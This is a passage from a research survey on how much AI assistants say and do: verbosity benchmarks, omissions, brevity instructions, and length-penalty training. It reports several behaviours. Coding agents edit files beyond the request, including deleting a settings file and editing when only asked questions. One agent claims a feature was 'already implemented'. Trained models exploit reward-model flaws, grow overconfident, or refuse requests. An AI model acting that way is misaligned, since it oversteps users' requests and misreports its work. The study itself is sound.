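| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1st) | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 (2nd) | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4 (3rd) | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (9th) | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
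| Claude Opus 4.5 (11th) | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 (14th) | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o (21st) | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (30th) | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (44th) | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| GLM-4.5 (76th) | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

At five or six characters a word, GPT-5.2's typical excess is about 15 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5's is about 50 and GLM-4.5's is about 250. GPT-5.2's excess amounts to one extra sentence, which few readers would mind.

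The top model dates from 2023, and Borisov and colleagues conclude that wordiness doesn't follow from capability. They also report a slight upward trend with release date (r = 0.21 across 57 models). Release date would account for about 4% of the variation between models, and the trend could easily be due to chance with so few models.

The differences between classes are more informative. GPT-5 has the lowest excess of any model on simple facts but a large excess on unclear messages, while GPT-4o is brief with unclear messages and wordy about code. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash replied with the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and a retired baseball number, among other things. Reasoning has no consistent effect. It barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's YapIndex, halved DeepSeek V3.2's and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

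Because YapScore ignores omissions, a program that replied "OK" to every prompt would have a YapIndex of about zero and rank first. Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct, reasoning that almost any assistant can handle such easy prompts. But the extra text can be wrong even when the answer is right. In one of their examples, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet, then adds that Pluto is wider, although the diameters it gives show that Pluto is half as wide. YapScore counts that false claim the same way as any other extra sentence.

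Every prompt in YapBench calls for a short reply, so the results can't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo fits the length of its answers to the request or gives short answers to everything. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks that need detail as a control.

### Hardware questions with accepted answers

*When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions that people had asked for their own purposes. The 363 questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and were about the languages engineers use to describe digital circuits. For each question, the asker had marked one human answer as accepted, which is unusually direct evidence that it met their need. One of four models (Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1) also answered each question, and 19 hardware engineers compared its answer with the accepted one.

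| Engineers' judgment | Accepted human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose: unneeded background, summaries or digressions | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Redundant: repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| More readable of the pair | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The engineers also found that 49.0% of the model answers covered the main content of the accepted answer only partly or not at all. Since 69.1% were verbose, at least 18% must have been both verbose and incomplete by this standard. The accepted answer isn't always the best one, so 49.0% is not an error rate, but the overlap shows that a long answer can still miss what an expert thought worth saying.

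The engineers in the study could see from the labels which answer came from a model, so those who expected padding may have found it more readily. One engineer judged each question, although a second person relabelled a subset and agreed 91.5% of the time. Some of the redundancy may also be reasonable, since a model that can't tell which fault the asker has may list several repairs.

The engineers often found the model's answer easier to read even though they called most model answers verbose. Hu and colleagues attribute this to fluent, well-organised presentation. This could be one source of length bias, since raters who reward headings and smooth prose may also reward the padding that comes with them.

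Some of the surplus was apparently easy to remove. Hu and colleagues built a system in which several copies of a model debate an answer and trim it. The system cut the number of alternative solutions by 37% and the surrounding text by 31%, and the trimmed answers agreed with the accepted answers at least as well as the untrimmed ones did. Model judges did most of the scoring in that part of the study, so its results are weaker evidence than the engineers' judgments.

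### Short replies in counselling

Sometimes the right reply is only a word or two. *When Less Is More* (Qi, August 2026) examines brief responses in counselling conversations, such as "uh-huh", "I see" and "that sounds difficult". These show that the counsellor is listening and leave the client free to continue. Qi selected 883 moments in Chinese, Japanese and English conversations where a human counsellor had responded this way, and asked models to write the next reply.

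GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response in Chinese or Japanese when given a general instruction to reply as the counsellor. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, compared with five for the human counsellors. When instructed to prefer a minimal response while the client was still describing feelings or experiences, it gave one 97% of the time in Chinese and 82% in Japanese. For Llama 3, an open model that Qi tested in English, the rate of minimal responses rose from 0% to 95%.

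Qi concludes that models can produce minimal responses but don't reliably recognise when they fit. The zeros support this conclusion about models' default behaviour. The high rates show less about judgment, because every moment in the test called for a minimal response, and a program that always said "uh-huh" would have scored 100%. In the two collections of text-based counselling that Qi analysed, only 4% to 5% of the human counsellors' turns were minimal, so that program would usually give the wrong kind of reply in a real session. A test of timing would also need to include moments when the counsellor said more.

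Qi also had two model judges score the replies with an existing rubric for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, which has a maximum average of 2.25. GPT-5.4's long Chinese replies scored 2.23, and the human counsellors' replies scored 0.46. The same judges separately rated how likely each reply was to interrupt the client, from 0 to 5. The long replies scored 3.62 and the human ones 0.12. The judges could evidently detect this problem with long replies, but the quality rubric didn't measure it, so training a model on the quality score alone would teach it to interrupt clients.

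### Instructions to be brief

Telling a model to be brief can increase factual errors. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish, with either a neutral instruction or one such as "Answer the question briefly". Many questions presented a false story from a satirical website as fact. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections, though no country had such a plan. Instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20%.

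*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), a summary of the results by one of the researchers, suggests that rebutting a mistake effectively usually takes more words than going along with it. The user needs the correction, so an answer that drops it to save space is incomplete as well as wrong. But lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because "No country does" is shorter than most invented answers. A model may also treat "briefly" as a request for a name without an argument, or it may need to write out some reasoning to detect that the premise is false. None of the 17 models reasoned before replying, so the effect could be smaller in current assistants that do. Le Jeune and colleagues expected reasoning models to fail in different ways and left them for later work.

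A newer study, Hakim's *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), found that brevity can also improve accuracy. Hakim ran 31 open models on 1,485 standard test problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. When Hakim limited replies to 50 words for mathematics and ten for reading comprehension, the large models' accuracy on those 115 problems rose by 26.3 percentage points, from about 40% to 66%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. Hakim argues that the large models had made mistakes because they elaborated too much.

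Some of this gain comes from how Hakim chose the problems. Large models had done unusually badly on them, so almost any change to the prompt would probably correct some answers. Small models had done unusually well on the same problems, and the fall in their scores also fits this explanation, although it is much smaller than the large models' gain. Hakim didn't try the limits on the other 1,370 problems. If they did no harm there, the gain over the whole set would be about two points.

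Brevity also didn't help with every kind of problem. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the large models remained as far behind as before. Hakim suggests that elaboration is useful for these questions because they require combining several sentences. That would also fit the results for false stories, where a model has to check the premise before answering. A length limit probably helps when it removes surplus text and does harm when it removes part of the correction or the working, so developers would need to test it on both kinds of request.

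### Needed content left out

Medicine has some of the clearest tests for omission, because clinicians can specify what a safe answer must contain. *IatroBench* (2026) measures the clinical content that models leave out, mostly in answers to lay people. It cites an evaluation by Wu and colleagues, who tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a doctor consulted a specialist. Omissions made up 76.6% of the clinical errors, so a test that looked only for false statements would have missed about three-quarters of them. The figure doesn't show how often answers were incomplete. *IatroBench* proposes that models learn to withhold information when safety training penalises dangerous statements heavily and dangerous silence hardly at all.

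Model judges are poor at noticing when something is missing from a text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, measured how well a judge separates faulty texts from sound ones, using a score (the AUC) on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.811 on texts containing a wrong statement and 0.575, close to guessing, on notes with something missing. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 6.5% of the sound notes, it caught only 8.3% of the omissions. The two scores come from different sets of texts, so the exact difference between them is uncertain.

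Soumik's judges did much better with answers that had been cut short, but a clinical note that omits a drug allergy can still read well. Telling the judge to check for completeness may not help. When the researchers added such an instruction, the judge flagged more of the texts with a wrong statement (96.8%, up from 87.8%), but also more of the sound ones (72.9%, up from 52.8%), so it was no more accurate overall. None of these texts had omissions, so the instruction might still help with notes that do.

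### Agents that change more than was asked

Coding agents can exceed a request by making unneeded changes to files. This is easier to measure than surplus prose because researchers can undo a change and see whether it mattered. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful solutions that 18 models wrote for programming tasks. They removed each block of changed code in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They did the same with the human developers' solutions.

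On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11% of the agents' blocks of code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, the shares were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers. When Goel and colleagues used a stricter check that also compared how the programs behaved, the agents were 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers on SWE-bench Verified. Agents and developers therefore have similar shares of unneeded code, and counting changed lines greatly overstates how much agents overdo their code.

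Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers tested, 89% changed what the program does, for instance by suppressing an error message on some inputs. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

The results look worse for models when the task is very small. Zhu and colleagues, whose example of a 60-line repair for a one-line bug appears earlier, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short functions, so they knew the smallest repair. Many strong models fixed the bug but rewrote much of the function. Asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess editing by about a third. It also raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points, perhaps because the existing code was almost entirely correct and each unnecessary change could break it.

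An agent can also act when the user wanted only an answer. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one case, the user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and already implemented.

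A model judge counted the faults, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documents. Those edits met the researchers' definition of the fault, but the checker did not consider them material changes. After weighting for how they had chosen the ten cases, Lim and Neo estimate that the checker would have upheld 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. Some of the edits may also have been welcome, because "Why is this slow?" can be an indirect request to make it faster. Similarly, when Clark's caller asked "Do you close before seven tonight?", she was usually told the closing time. A wrong guess is worse, though, when it leads to an edit.

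*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with a more serious result. Four agents received the same harmless request to tidy up, and three deleted an old settings file. The study also warns against test prompts that list what the agent may touch, because the agent then only has to match its actions to the list, and the test no longer shows whether it can infer the limits of a request.

### Requests that remain untested

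In these tests, models often say or change too much by default, and a short instruction can alter the amount considerably. It is much less clear whether they can adjust the amount to each asker without being told, because most of the tests use requests that all call for the same adjustment. A model that was always terse would do well on YapBench and in the counselling test, and one that always wrote everything it knew would do well on a test that counted only omissions. Testing the same model, with the same instructions, on some requests that call for less and some that call for more would reveal either habit.

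None of the tests gives an assistant the same question from people with different purposes, such as the cook, the child and the technician who ask about boiling water. YapBench could easily do this by adding a sentence of context to some of its factual prompts. For example, "What is the freezing point of water in Celsius?" needs a longer answer if the asker is about to store seawater samples in a freezer.

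The tests here also leave out everyday explanations. Hardware engineers and counsellors have professional standards for a good reply, but no test covers someone who wants to understand a mortgage, choose a school or plan a week in a new city. The tests of answers also don't include messages that combine several jobs, like the tenant's request for advice and a letter, or long conversations in which a learner's needs change. No test covers spoken replies.

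In nearly all of these studies, someone other than the asker decided what the asker needed. The accepted answers on Stack Overflow come closest to the asker's own judgment, but those askers never saw the models' answers. A future study could show people both kinds of answer while they still have the problem, and record whether they then solve it.

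## Training experiments on the amount said

Developers can change how much an assistant says by changing what they reward in training. The crudest method penalizes every token, whatever the question. More informed methods consider other answers to the same question, the length the asker requested, or criteria written for that question. Most published experiments test whether answers can get shorter without getting worse, which is a narrower aim than giving each asker an appropriate amount of information.

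Many of these experiments use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt. A reply's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the group. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely.

### A flat price per token

A flat penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each token from the reward model's score:

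$$\text{reward}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$, an extra 50 tokens cost two points, whether they warn about a dangerous dose or repeat the question.

Such a penalty may work only if the model can already write good short answers. In an experiment from *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model had to multiply a list of numbers. After 50,000 steps of initial training, it could reach the right answer in replies of medium length, and a length penalty then made it accurate and fast. The same penalty failed when the researchers applied it earlier.

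Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of a flat penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on general requests, using an openly available Skywork reward model to supply $r$. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times. They then tested the model on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on open trivia questions (TriviaQA), where it also had to state how likely its answer was to be correct.

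| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The stronger penalty shortened replies by 17%, as intended, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused these changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problem.

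Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. When a developer removes the gain from exploiting one flaw in a reward model, training exploits another. In their explanation, a length penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not certain, but", and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. They didn't test whether those higher scores caused the change.

Their explanation also accounts better for the rise in confidence than for the fall in accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. Trivia answers are only a few words long, so the penalty can't have lowered accuracy much by removing useful detail. The model's recall of facts seems to have worsened for some other reason, which the experiment doesn't identify.

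The size of the loss is uncertain too. The 95% interval for open-question accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at $\lambda = 4$ are close to what chance could produce. The experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and capped replies at 256 tokens during training.

It is hard to predict which trait a length penalty will disturb. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a similar penalty became too cautious and refused requests. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to posts describing a quarrel in which other readers thought the poster was at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for the model and the post. That suggests a length penalty could encourage flattery, but their own penalised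 models gave in to users' objections no more reliably than before.

### A price relative to other correct answers

A harder problem usually needs more working, so a flat penalty charges more for it. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by comparing each correct reply with the model's other correct replies to the same problem. Their method, which later papers call RLOO-LP, uses the reward

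$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ is correct}\,]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell(y) - \mu(x)}{s(x)}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the reply's length, and $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of correct replies to problem $x$. The strength $\alpha$ is at least 0 and below 1. A wrong reply gets 0 regardless of length, and a correct one gets more than $1-\alpha$, so even a very long correct reply gets more than a wrong one.

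Suppose a model writes two correct replies, of 300 and 500 tokens, and a wrong one of 100. The correct replies average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, so they lie one standard deviation either side of the average. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the rewards are

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.269 \approx 0.89, \qquad 1 - 0.4 \times 0.731 \approx 0.71, \qquad 0.$$

RLOO-LP compares each reward with the average of the others, which gives advantages of about +0.54, +0.26 and −0.80. Training therefore discourages the wrong reply and encourages both correct ones, especially the shorter one. If the correct replies had been 3,000 and 5,000 tokens long, the rewards would have been the same, whereas a flat penalty per token would have been ten times as large for each.

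Arora and Zanette tried this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. The largest saving was on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, where the model had been wasting the most tokens. It used about 50% fewer there, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems it used 30% fewer and lost one point of accuracy. On problems from a competition for strong students it used 16% fewer and became slightly more accurate.

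Other methods also protect wrong answers from being rewarded for brevity. In *Just-Enough Thinking*, the method of Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, only correct replies can earn a length reward. *ERR+* (2026) gives short wrong replies no bonus but still charges long wrong ones. ALP, which Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare with RLOO-LP, multiplies the charge per token by the share of attempts at that problem that succeed:

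$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ is correct}\,] - \beta\,\ell(y)\,\max\!\big(\text{acc}(x),\, 1/G\big).$$

$G$ is the number of attempts. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the penalty for a 1,000-token reply is 0.09 on a problem that the model solves nine times in ten, and 0.01 on one that it solves once in ten.

Rewards of this kind don't always make replies shorter. Han and colleagues also train the model on reasoning they have cut off early, to give it examples of stopping sooner. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model used 46% fewer tokens on Olympiad problems and solved 4.6 percentage points more of them. On GSM8K, where it had been answering too quickly, its replies grew by 29% and its accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.8%.

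Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three models with different length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One model solved 24.7% of a set of competition problems using about 6,600 tokens each, and 19.5% when trained with no penalty, using more than 12,000. With longer reasoning, the model's most common answer to a problem was right more often, but its individual attempts differed from that answer more often. The best penalty strength varied between models and methods, so a developer has to find it by trial.

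### Requests without an answer key

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer, so a length reward can't depend on correctness. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, replace "correct" with "better than the average reply to this prompt". They compute each reply's advantage $A_i$ from quality alone and only then add a bonus:

$$\widetilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i.$$

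The coefficient $h_i$ is positive only for replies that score above average on quality and are shorter than the typical above-average reply. The strength $\lambda_g$ is larger when the good replies have similar scores and smaller when one is clearly the best, so brevity mostly affects the choice between replies of similar quality.

The bonus needs to come after the comparison because adding it earlier can change how training treats the other replies. Suppose four replies have quality scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, which average 0.575. The third is slightly above average, so training would encourage it. If a developer adds a brevity bonus of 0.04 to the first reply's reward, the average rises to 0.585, and training would discourage the third reply even though its score is the same. Weng and colleagues applied an earlier method, GR³, to stored replies and found that it reversed 11.7%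 of advantages in this way with graded scores, but only 0.3% when each score was simply good or bad. Methods built for right-or-wrong problems may therefore misdirect training on open-ended ones.

The table shows average scores on three benchmarks, which cover precise instructions, difficult questions and creative writing. GRLC is another method that includes length in the reward before the comparison.

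| Training | Qwen3-4B: score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| Weng and colleagues' method | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

Their method cut length by about 32% and kept nearly all of the gain from quality training. When they let below-average replies earn the brevity bonus too, Qwen3-4B kept only 75% of the gain at a similar length. This comparison is the most direct test here of the rule that a short answer should earn a brevity bonus only if it is also good.

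However, the averages don't show that quality training alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score for following precise instructions from 53.0 to 40.1, or that adding length control took it to 39.0. The token counts include hidden reasoning, so they don't show how much shorter the visible answers became. A model judge graded the difficult questions and the creative writing, so those scores are weak evidence of whether the replies contained what an asker needed.

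### Reward models that separate length from quality

Another approach is to correct the reward model and leave the rest of training unchanged. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early attempt, trains a small extra model to absorb the effect of length on raters' choices, then discards it before reinforcement learning. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one that tracks length and one that doesn't, and uses only the second to train the assistant.

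Both methods either assume a roughly linear relationship between length and score or leave its form open. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve, so the benefit of extra words can level off. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a second network to predict an unwanted trait, such as relative length, from the reward model's internal state, and penalise the reward model when the trait can be predicted. The same procedure works for formatting and flattery.

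Correcting for length in training can remove credit for needed detail, as it can on leaderboards. Singhal and colleagues balanced comparisons by length, with mixed results. According to Lamparth and colleagues, an assistant trained on the balanced Stack data won 57% of the time against the ordinary version, while one trained on the balanced RLCD data won 44%. In a later test by Bu and colleagues, the assistant trained with balancing gave replies of 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary assistant's replies by 45% to 25%.

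Bu and colleagues proposed a method, ALBM, that doesn't assume every request should treat length alike. It keeps ODIN's two outputs but recombines them with a weight learned from the prompt. In simplified form,

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + w(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y).$$

A request for a thorough comparison can have a large $w(x)$, while a question about a date can have one near zero. GPT-4o preferred the resulting assistant by 37% to 28%, with ties making up the rest. That assistant's replies averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the alternative. These results come from one training run and one judge. The weight comes from raters' comparisons, so it reflects how much length raters liked for that sort of request. It also rewards useful and useless sentences of the same length equally.

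### Why a fixed test can't certify a fix

Researchers often check a reward model corrected for length bias on a fixed collection of answers. If its scores no longer rise with length, the correction appears to have worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric computed on such a collection can, in general, predict what will happen when an assistant trains on the corrected reward, even if the metric also uses the true quality of every answer.

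Their proof constructs a counterexample. Take a reward that adds up three traits of an answer, namely length, confidence and real quality, and a fix that removes length from the sum. In the test collection the three traits are unrelated. Now use the corrected reward to train four models that start with different habits. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the fix changes the trained model's average confidence and quality by

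$$-\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}.$$

The covariances describe which traits go together in the starting model's writing. If its longer answers tend to be more hedged, the first covariance is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the model more confident. Removing that reward also lowers the quality of its answers if the longer ones tend to be better. The four models differ in whether quality rises or falls and whether confidence changes, but the test collection gives the same results for all four because it contains none of their answers.

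The remedy is to train the model, or at least have it write many answers and keep those with the highest corrected reward scores, and then measure the quality and other traits of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues took the second approach, using a correction published by Huang and colleagues that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across answers to many different prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the *same* prompt, which are the ones compared in training, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one of the five reward models, accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 3.6 percentage points.

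A correction that Fein and colleagues had proposed did better, improving general answers with four of the five reward models and worsening them with the fifth. Several people worked on both papers, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting flaws in preference training, many of them about length. In five of these, quality fell in at least one setting, though two of the five cases came from their own retests. Twelve others reported better answers after training but didn't measure enough other traits to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the fix's effect on the trained assistant's quality. None measured the trained assistant's confidence. Many of these fixes may work well, but the published evidence isn't enough to show that they do.

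### Stated length limits

A limit in the request, such as "in under 100 words", gives the trainer a target without any guessing. For a requested length $L$, a suitable reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ is correct}\,] - \alpha\,|\ell(y) - L|,$$

which charges for falling short as well as for running over. For an upper limit, the charge would apply only above $L$. Han and colleagues mention L1, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model keep to an explicit token limit, and point out that it is hard to choose the right limit when problems differ in difficulty.

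Some length limits are set by trainers rather than askers. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares several, including a hard cutoff at 8,000 or 16,000 tokens and a soft version whose penalty grows gradually before the cutoff. The asker never sees these limits, so they can't reflect what the asker wants.

Training on stated limits helps people who know how much they want, but not the traveller who asks about the last train. Obeying a limit also doesn't make an answer proportionate, as the station clerk's two twelve-word replies show.

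### Criteria written for each question

A rubric can name the facts that a particular answer needs, which a length target can't. Weng and colleagues tested rewards from prompt-level rubrics, a reward model, and a model judge that gave one overall score. Without length control, all three made Qwen3-4B's replies 9% to 12% longer. The rubrics raised its score for precise instructions from 29.2 to 33.1, while the reward model lowered it to 26.9. The judge raised it to 32.9, almost as much as the rubrics, so the separate criteria may not have caused the improvement.

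Rubrics tend to encourage long answers because people fill them with criteria such as "mentions X", which, like a recall score, don't penalize excess. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things a reply should contain. Replies that met more of these criteria were longer, but meeting more of the criteria about what to leave out was not linked to length.

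*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about sound recordings. When the model was rewarded only for the final answer, its replies shrank until they were nearly empty. With rubric rewards for the reasoning but no length penalty, its replies grew until training became unstable. With both rubric rewards and a length penalty, their length stayed steady. This shows that the two pressures balanced, but not that each reply was as long as its question needed.

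A simulated user could supply the criteria indirectly. A language model would play the traveller, read the reply and choose where to wait, and the reward would depend on whether the traveller got home. The developer would have to penalise long replies, because a language model doesn't get bored reading them. The developer would also have to leave the replacement bus out of the traveller's script, or a reply that didn't mention the bus would succeed anyway. Such training could also reward the assistant for asking a well-chosen question. None of the experiments above trained an assistant this way or varied the asker's purpose while keeping the question the same.

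### From hidden reasoning to visible answers

Much of the evidence for length penalties comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer and most of the tokens are reasoning that the user needn't read. Shortening that reasoning saves tokens with no loss to the user if the answer stays right, but shortening the visible answer can remove information the user needed, and a correctness check may not detect the omission.

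RLOO-LP would favor the worse reply in the station example. "At 23:14" and "At 23:14, but it's a bus tonight, leaving from the front entrance" both give the correct time, so a program that checks the time would pass both. They are two and twelve words long, with an average of seven and a standard deviation of five. With length measured in words and $\alpha = 0.4$, their rewards are 0.89 and 0.71, the same as for the two mathematics solutions. If these are the only two replies, the one that mentions the bus has an advantage of −0.18, so training makes it less likely.

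In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, models trained only on mathematics also gave shorter replies to questions about science, common sense and code, with little loss of accuracy. The accuracy scores don't measure whether those replies left out caveats or explanations.

Training on one kind of request can change the length of replies to another, even without a length penalty. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the original model's replies to everyday requests averaged 668 tokens. After training with automatic checks of correctness, they averaged about 437. After training with a reward model, the average ranged from 400 tokens when the training prompts were all mathematics to 729 when they were all chat. Replies to mathematics problems stayed close to their original length in every case. Developers who want proportionate everyday answers therefore need to include everyday requests in their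 training prompts, including some that call for a long reply.

### A reward for proportion

A reward for proportionate answers needs a target for each question and asker, and it must penalize omissions as well as excess. The earlier specification for scoring the station replies can provide both if its penalties (10 points for leaving out the time or the traveller's bus, 0.1 for each unneeded word) become negative rewards. If a model writes all four replies in one group, the advantages are as follows.

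| Reply | Traveller: reward | Advantage | Poster checker: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | −10 | −4.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Time and bus | 0 | +5.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Time and comparison | −11 | −5.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Time, bus and comparison | −1 | +4.5 | −2 | −1 |

Training would push the model towards mentioning the bus to someone going home and towards giving only the time to someone checking a poster. The model could learn this only if the prompts included both kinds of asker and some clue to tell them apart.

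Many developers divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which here would make a trivial fault count for more than a serious one. The standard deviation is 5.0 for the traveller and 0.7 for the poster checker, so leaving the traveller without the bus would have an advantage of −0.9, while giving the poster checker 20 unneeded words would have one of −1.4. Weng and colleagues switched this division off in their experiments, and it should probably also be off when training with a reward that depends on the stakes.

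The separate penalty for false statements matters more in training than in testing, because without it the model may learn to invent facts to fill gaps. The trained model also needs testing on requests it hasn't seen. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery along with quality, and repeating the training from at least two different starting models. Their results suggest including open factual questions in the tests, since multiple-choice accuracy didn't change when accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points. Comparing the trained model with one from an otherwise identical run without the new reward would show which changes the reward caused.

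The experiment should also report reply length separately for requests that need more and requests that need less. This would distinguish a model that has learned to be brief, which shortens its replies to both, from one that has learned something about how much a request needs, which gives the traveller a longer reply and the poster checker a shorter one.

Writing the specifications takes the most work, because training may require thousands of them. Weng and colleagues used 13,000 prompts. A language model could draft the specifications, but a missing item does more harm in training than in a test. If the draft for the traveller omits the bus, the reward counts every mention of it as ten wasted words, and the assistant learns to leave it out.

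## Studies of when an assistant should ask first

An assistant that can't tell which of several things an asker wants can answer briefly on its best guess, answer broadly enough to cover several possibilities, or ask a clarifying question. A question makes the asker read it, reply and wait again, so it is worth asking only if the reply could change what the assistant does next.

### What a question is worth

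Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, treat asking as a problem of value of information, meaning how much better the expected result becomes if the assistant learns something before acting. In slightly simplified notation, the value of asking question $q$ is

$$V(q \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y) \mid h, q, o\big]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y) \mid h\big].$$

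Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the asker's reply to the clarifying question, $y$ is the assistant's answer and $U(y)$ is the answer's value to the asker. The formula is the expected value of the best answer after hearing the reply, minus the expected value of the best answer without asking.

In the museum example, the short reply is worth 10 to someone who wants to go today and 4 to someone choosing a day, and the timetable is worth 7 to either. Suppose the whole message is "Hours?" and people with either plan are equally likely to send it. Both replies then have an expected value of 7. If the museum first asks "Is that for today?", it can send each person the better reply, for an expected value of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 7 = 8.5$. Asking adds 1.5, so it is worthwhile only if the inconvenience of the extra turn takes away less than 1.5.

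| Message | Chance the sender wants to go today | Best simple reply | After asking | Value of asking | Value of asking if a two-part reply is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
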